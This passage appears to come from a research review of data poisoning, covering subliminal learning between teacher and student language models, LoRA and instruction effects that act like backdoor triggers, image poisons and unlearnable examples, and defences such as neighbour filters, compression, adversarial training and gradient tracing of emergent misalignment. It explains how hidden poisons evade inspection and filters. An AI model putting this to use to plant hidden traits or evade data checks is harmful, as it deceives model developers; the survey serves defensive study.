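A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. Witches' Brew has to search for pictures whose gradient points in the attacker's direction, but here the shared weights produce that alignment without a search.

A toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how training on numbers can also transfer a preference. Both weights start at 0. The model's number output is $a + b$, and its preference for cats is $a$. The teacher has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so its number output and its preference for cats are both 1. The student is trained only to match the teacher's number output. Raising either weight increases that output equally, so training brings both weights to 0.5. The student's number output is now correct, and its preference for cats has risen from 0 to 0.5. If the preference for cats were $a -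 b$ instead, the same training would bring both weights to 0.5, but the preference would stay at 0.

The theorem covers a single step and doesn't predict how strongly a preference will show. It also applies to a teacher whose weights have changed. In most of these experiments the teacher has exactly the same weights as the untrained student and differs only in its instructions, so something other than a weight change has to connect teacher and student.

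Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, suggest that the connection is a steering vector, a direction that researchers can add to a model's internal numbers to change its behaviour. They measured the average shift that the instruction causes:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the internal numbers, $x$ is a training prompt, and $s_{\text{trait}}$ and $s_{\text{neutral}}$ are the instruction with and without the preference. When Blank and colleagues removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote its lists, the students learned almost nothing about the animal. When the researchers replaced the instruction with the direction, the students still acquired the preference from the lists. The students had learned a similar direction, and undoing the change along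 it removed more than half of the effect.

This account also predicts which preferences will transfer. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals. For four of them, adding the direction to the original model didn't make it favour the animal, and the preferences for those four didn't transfer either.

### What links a number to a cat?

A steering vector explains what the student learns, but not why a liking for cats would alter a list of numbers. *Token Entanglement in Subliminal Learning* (Zur et al., 2025) proposes an answer. A model has far more tokens than internal dimensions, so the tokens' directions must overlap, much as features do under superposition. Raising the probability of "owl" therefore also raises the probability of certain numbers, such as "087". Zur and colleagues also found that putting "087" in a prompt can make a model favour owls.

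Schrodi and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026), trained students only on tokens that were not entangled in this way, and the preference still transferred. A table of numbers and their linked animals is therefore not enough to interpret the lists. They traced most of the effect to a small share of positions where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers, and masking those positions largely removed the effect. Cloud and colleagues had also found that shuffling the numbers within each reply destroys the effect, as Hadley and Gultepe note in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). Shuffling doesn't change which numbers appear or how often, so those counts can't be what carries the preference.

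Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the link is meaningful or an accident of one model's weights. A cat-loving model might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives, and a person could in principle discover a meaningful link like this. The researchers added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful links and create more accidental ones. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another.

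This favours accidental links, but the evidence comes from only one kind of noise test, with about eight animals and two fairly small models. Noise might also make a model easier to change in general, which the researchers could check by fine-tuning the noisy copies on an openly stated preference. They acknowledge that the test doesn't prove accidental links cause the effect in ordinary models.

Their account is compatible with a steering vector. Blank and colleagues argue that the vector itself means "cat" but has side effects on the numbers that are specific to one model. The two groups disagree, however, about teachers that receive written instructions. Hadley and Gultepe found that students learned a steering vector only if the researchers had used one to create the teacher's preference. When they tried to train a vector directly on lists from an instructed teacher, no preference transferred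 reliably. The two groups used different models and measured their vectors differently, so applying both methods to the same students would be a useful next test. Amjith and colleagues' results somewhat favour Blank and colleagues' account. When they added one constant vector to an untrained model, its representations of unrelated pictures shifted towards the teacher's subject more than the students' had.

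### Is it an artefact of low-rank fine-tuning?

Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights $W_0$ alone and learns a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the correction can contain, and $\alpha$ sets its size. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was weak at very low ranks, strengthened as the rank rose, and then weakened again. The original model named a wolf in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training on a wolf-loving teacher's lists, it did so in 20.8 per cent at rank 8, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training.

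The effect depended just as much on the model's standing instructions, a short text that appears before every conversation. One student was trained with instructions that called it ChatGPT. It named a wolf in 97.9 per cent of answers when tested with the same instructions, and in 0.9 per cent when tested with instructions that called it Qwen, its real name. The instructions behave much like a backdoor trigger, although nobody chose them for that purpose. When Nief and colleagues switched off the learned correction only at the word "Qwen" in another student's instructions, most of that student's preference disappeared.

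The phenomenon may not be entirely an artefact of low-rank training. When Blank and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, students still learned the teacher's steering vector, though more weakly and less consistently, and they didn't show the preference. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI doesn't disclose. The theorem about shared weights has no condition on rank, so low-rank training may strengthen the effect without causing it.

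The optimiser also matters. In Blank and colleagues' tests, plain gradient descent didn't transfer the preferences, because a few weights with very large gradients dominated each step. Adam, a common optimiser that scales each weight's step separately, let a weak but consistent signal build up.

### Opaque data without an optimiser

These number lists fail the naming test more thoroughly than any learned image poison. Cloud and colleagues showed them to other language models, including thousands of examples at once, but none could identify the animal. Hadley and Gultepe found no trace of the animal in the original model's activations as it read the lists. They found a faint trace in the gradients, but only when a steering vector had created the teacher's preference, and they could recognise it only because they already knew which animals to look for.

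The lists still have a definite effect on the student, which people can describe in a few words. Training data can therefore be opaque even without an optimiser. The lists are opaque because their effect depends on chance details of one model's weights, and nobody can see those details in the data. If learned image poisons depend partly on similar details, a person could study the altered photographs indefinitely without learning why they work.

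The explanation may be easier to find in the trained model. Amjith and colleagues translated the change in a student's weights into words and could identify what nearly every student had picked up, including subjects that never appeared in its generated pictures. Egan and colleagues didn't need to know what kind of preference to look for. They trained students from the same teacher on several tasks and looked for the weight change that was most consistent across them, since the teacher's preference is present whatever the task. When they amplified that change, the model began mentioning the teacher's preferred animal in answers to unrelated questions.

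## Are poisons that people cannot interpret also harder to detect?

Huang and colleagues reasoned that their poisons would be hard to detect because people would struggle to interpret them. Whether this follows depends on what detection involves, and there are at least four ways to deal with a poison. A person can look through the training data for signs of tampering. A program can flag suspicious examples or whole datasets. The victim can train in a way that weakens any poisons without checking for them. And once a model has made a known mistake, an investigator can trace it back to the data. The first method requires a person to see something recognisable in the pictures, but the other three may not.

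### Looking at the pictures

Hand-crafted clean-label poisons, such as Shafahi and colleagues' altered photographs, already pass visual inspection. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) also say in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* that human annotators do not easily detect such poisons. The learned changes that Biggio and colleagues made to handwritten digits in 2012, however, visibly altered the strokes. Whether a person can see a poison seems to depend mainly on how much the attacker may change each pixel, and that limit applies equally to learned and hand-crafted poisons.

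Even a visible mark can go unnoticed in a large dataset. At five seconds per picture, one person would need about 69 hours to look through CIFAR-10, which is small by current standards.

### Watching the training run

Huang and colleagues concluded that nobody could detect the poisoning from the curves recorded during training, because those for clean and poisoned runs looked the same. They compared the same three groups of 72 clean or poisoned networks in which they had tracked the loss on the target. In every group, the networks fitted the training data after about 20,000 steps, and accuracy on held-out pictures levelled off at about 80 per cent.

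The evidence is convincing, though it covers only one target, and it has little to do with interpretation. A targeted attack causes one extra mistake, which lowers accuracy on a test set of 10,000 pictures by 0.01 percentage points, whether a person designed the poison or a program learned it. Only the loss curve for the target separated the three groups, and a victim doesn't know which picture's loss to plot.

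Unlearnable examples affect the curves differently. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023), Zhu, Yu and Gao trained networks on five kinds of poisoned CIFAR-10, and the networks correctly classified at least 99.98 per cent of held-out pictures with the same noise. Zhu, Yu and Gao point out that this could reassure a victim who has no clean test pictures. Such high accuracy could also be a warning, because a network trained normally on CIFAR-10 gets only about 95 per cent of held-out pictures right.

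### Detectors that assume a collision

Peri and colleagues designed a filter for feature-collision poisons. It uses a network already trained on clean data to find each training picture's $k$ nearest neighbours in feature space, and discards the picture if its label is not the most common one among them. The filter therefore discards a poisoned frog picture whose neighbours are mostly aeroplanes. Poisons for the same target lie close together, so they could outnumber the aeroplanes among the neighbours, but not if $k$ is more than twice the number of poisons.

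The researchers made 16 sets of 50 feature-collision poisons, all of which had worked on an undefended network. With $k$ set to 5,000, the neighbour filter removed 799 of the 800 poisons and only 0.6 per cent of the clean pictures, and every attack failed. A simpler filter, which removes the pictures furthest from the average of their class, removed 395 of the poisons. The neighbour filter also removed nearly all convex polytope poisons, along with 4.3 per cent of the clean pictures.

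The filter works because its designers knew where the poisons would lie. Later results support Huang and colleagues' suspicion that it would work less well on learned poisons. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) tested several filters on gradient-matching poisons and found that the filters protected much less well than changing the training procedure did. Learned poisons can therefore be harder to detect with a program that looks for collisions. A neighbour test in earlier layers might work better, because Huang and colleagues' other plots showed 50 poisons among the target's class there. It is unclear whether anyone has tried this.

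Some hand-crafted poisons get past the same filters. Geiping and colleagues used 500 *Bullseye Polytope* poisons against a network with only its last layer retrained. The attack still succeeded 75 per cent of the time after filtering with the neighbour test. Two other filters stopped it completely: activation clustering, which groups pictures by the internal activations they produce, and spectral signatures, which flags pictures that stand out along the direction in which the features vary most.

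Geiping and colleagues also put a patch of 4 by 4 pixels on 5 per cent of the training pictures. In one version the patch was the Firefox logo, which is about as easy to interpret as a poison can be. The backdoor worked 80 per cent of the time without a defence, and between 77 and 87 per cent of the time after each of the three filters, even though the researchers had given each filter the exact number of poisons. A person who saw a few of these pictures together could probably explain the attack, but the filters mostly failed to detect it.

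Filtering can also fail on text. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found a poison that survived all 11 data-level defences they tested.

### Finding a pattern without understanding it

A program can also detect a poison by a statistical regularity that has no meaning to people. Zhu and colleagues built two such detectors for unlearnable examples.

The simpler detector trains a very small network on the suspect dataset and measures how much of the data the network can fit. Small networks fit ordinary photographs badly, but they can often fit unlearnable noise because it is linearly separable or close to it. The detector flags the dataset if the network fits more than 70 per cent of the pictures. A two-layer network fitted 57 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 and at least 97 per cent of each of six poisoned versions. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fitted 27 per cent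 of the clean pictures and at least 83 per cent of the poisoned ones. A purely linear model missed two of the six poisons on CIFAR-100 because it fitted only about 40 per cent of the pictures.

The other detector relies on an effect that the researchers observed in experiments but did not fully explain. They changed the brightness of every training picture by half of the full range, trained an 18-layer network on the result, and tested it on held-out pictures at normal brightness. Accuracy fell below 50 per cent with clean CIFAR-10 but stayed above 97 per cent with the six poisoned versions. The network could therefore still recognise the noise after a change that made the ordinary content much less useful.

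The brightness test may catch poisons that the simpler detector cannot, because a poison that lacks one regularity may still have another. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* presents autoregressive noise as a counterexample to linear separability, so this noise could get past a linear detector. But when Zhu and colleagues shifted the brightness of data with this noise, accuracy stayed above 90 per cent.

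In a wider set of tests with the 70 per cent threshold, the two-layer network missed one poisoned dataset and the linear model missed six. Neither raised a false alarm, but the tests seem to have included only three clean datasets, so they are weak evidence of how often a detector would wrongly flag an unusual but clean dataset. Strong random cropping and colour changes also hid the noise from the two-layer network, but the person running the detector can switch those changes off.

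The detectors test whole datasets and cannot identify which pictures are poisoned. When 60 per cent of the pictures were poisoned, the brightness test flagged all five kinds of noise tested. At 40 per cent it missed three, and at 20 per cent it missed four. This may not matter much for unlearnable examples, which do little harm unless they cover nearly all the data. But a targeted attack that alters 1 per cent of the pictures would almost certainly go unnoticed.

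### Weakening poisons without finding them

A victim who suspects unlearnable noise can try to remove it from every picture. *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, by Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023), does this with simple image compression. Zhu and colleagues, who compared it with their own defence on CIFAR-10, report that compression raised accuracy from 10 to 85 per cent for error-minimising noise, from 11 to 86 per cent for NTGA, and from 7 to 84 per cent for noise that raises a surrogate's loss.

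Compression did worst against one of the simplest poisons in the comparison, restoring accuracy to only 67 per cent. This poison divides the picture into 16 regions and gives each region a single random shift for every class, much like the hand-drawn squares that Yu and colleagues used. People can easily describe and make this noise but, like those squares, it is probably too coarse for compression to remove. Where the pattern sits in the image therefore matters more than whether anyone understands it.

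*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) examined how JPEG compression affects poisons aimed at image generators. In a set of 50 poisoned pictures, the pixel changes fell into two groups before compression, but afterwards they followed a single bell-shaped curve, like random errors. Compression had apparently replaced the optimised signal with its own noise, which would explain why it can work against the poisons without identifying the signal.

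Adversarial training takes more computation, and its success depends on the size of the perturbations used. Zhu and colleagues tested it against poisons with a perturbation limit of 8. Accuracy stayed below 30 per cent when the defender trained against perturbations of up to 2, but training against perturbations of up to 6 worked well. They also proved that if the images have enough pixels, an attacker whose limit is four times the defender's can always find noise that remains linearly separable, whatever changes the defender makes within the defender's limit. The defender therefore needs a good estimate of the poison's strength, but not of its pattern.

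Targeted poisons need a different procedure, because the victim doesn't know the target. Geiping and colleagues solved this by having the training program make its own poisons. At each step, the program randomly puts about three quarters of the batch into one group and uses the remaining pictures as stand-in targets. It picks a wrong label for these targets and runs five steps of gradient matching to turn the larger group into poisons that push the network toward that label. It then trains the network on both groups with their correct labels, so that the network learns to classify the targets correctly despite the poisons.

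The table shows how often six attacks succeeded with and without this defence. The attackers knew about the defence and, where possible, made their poisons on a network that used it.

| Attack | Type | What the victim trained | Undefended (%) | Defended (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MetaPoison* | Learned | Whole network, from scratch | 69.5 | 10.0 |
| Gradient matching | Learned | Whole network, from scratch | 90.0 | 0.0 |
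| *Bullseye Polytope* | Hand-crafted | All layers of a trained network | 80.0 | 8.3 |
| *Bullseye Polytope* | Hand-crafted | Last layer only | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Feature collision | Hand-crafted | Last layer only | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Hand-crafted | Last layer only | 55.6 | 3.3 |

The defence worked about as well on learned poisons as on hand-crafted ones. The researchers ran only about 20 trials for most attacks, and the standard error for *MetaPoison* is more than 9 percentage points, so the small differences between the results with the defence mean little.

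Surprisingly, training against gradient matching also stops feature collision. Geiping and colleagues' plots show collision poisons clustered around the target in an undefended network. In the defended network, the poisons no longer cluster there, and the network assigns the target's correct label to any that come close, even though they are labelled differently in the training data.

In the gradient-matching experiment, the defence reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures from 92 to 88 per cent and lengthened training from 16 minutes to more than four hours. The attacks used in training also have to be roughly similar to the real one. When the researchers trained against patches of random noise, the Firefox backdoor still worked 66 per cent of the time. Patches cut from other training pictures reduced this to 26 per cent.

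Huang and colleagues recommend an easier precaution, ensuring that no single source supplies a large share of the training data or of any one class. This limits how much poison an attacker can add, even if nobody can detect or understand it. It probably protects language models less, since Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents regardless of the training set's size.

### Tracing harm back to the data

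An investigator who has seen a model go wrong knows what the harm looks like, while filters usually run without this information. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used it to find training examples that make language models less safe. Their program computes the gradient that each training example would produce and gives high scores to examples whose gradients point the same way as those of harmful answers.

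The researchers tested this on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also starts to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They compared the 6,000 insecure examples in the training data with 6,000 similar but secure ones. They measured the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. An uninformative score gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model.

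A filter with a good AUC can still discard a lot of clean data. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a filter with an AUC of 0.865 would catch about 61 per cent of the insecure examples while removing 10 per cent of the secure ones. With 250 poisoned documents among a million clean ones, a filter with those rates would remove about 150 poisoned documents and 100,000 clean ones. Losing that much clean data might be acceptable, since about 100 poisoned documents would remain, and Souly and colleagues' attack failed with about that many.

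The method works much less well with models that haven't yet been trained on insecure code. When Reddy and colleagues computed the gradients with these original models, the AUC fell to 0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen. The signal also depends on the model. When they used the misaligned Qwen model to trace harmful answers written by the Mistral model, the AUC was 0.247, which means that secure code usually scored higher than insecure code.

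In another experiment, Reddy and colleagues used gradients to filter data before training. They scored the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, against known unsafe answers and removed the highest-scoring 20 per cent. They then attacked the trained models by adding an optimised string of text to harmful requests. The attack succeeded 37 per cent of the time against a Qwen model trained on the filtered data, compared with 47.7 per cent for one trained on the full dataset. When a language model instead read the examples and removed the 20 per cent it rated least safe, the attack succeeded 47.3 per cent of the time. Two other small models also became more resistant after gradient filtering.

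This is good evidence that a program can find data whose effect a reader would miss. But nobody designed the examples to do harm, so the experiment doesn't show how well the filter would work against an attacker who tried to evade it. More filtering also didn't always help. When the filter removed 40 per cent of the data, a Llama model was about as easy to attack as with no filtering.

A filter can also detect suspect examples before people interpret them. After filtering, Reddy and colleagues looked for what the removed examples had in common. In one set of mathematics problems, the filter had removed examples with failed code at 1.7 times the rate for the whole set. They suggest that such failures may weaken a model's safety, but stress that they have not tested this.

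### What would interpretation add?

None of these defences requires anyone to interpret a perturbation, but they do rely on assumptions about the poison, such as where it lies in feature space, how easily a small network can fit it, or how large the changes are. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to break it. Geiping and colleagues note that an attacker, while making the poisons, can also try to minimise any score used to filter out unusual pictures.

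Interpretation could help detection by separating the properties a poison needs from those it happens to have. Unlearnable noise can work without being linearly separable, but it probably has to be easier for a network to learn than the picture is, so a detector based on ease of learning would be harder to avoid. Similarly, targeted poisons can work without colliding with their target, but they must push the network towards the wrong answer. Geiping and colleagues' defence uses this more general property, which may be why it also works on attacks it did not train against.

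The gradient explanation is still the most general one for learned targeted poisons, but it is awkward to use because the defender has to guess the target. If researchers could identify the features that these poisons give a network, they might look for those features without knowing the target. The best test of this idea would be to describe the features using poisons from several known attacks, build a detector from the description alone, and try it on poisons from an attack they had not studied.
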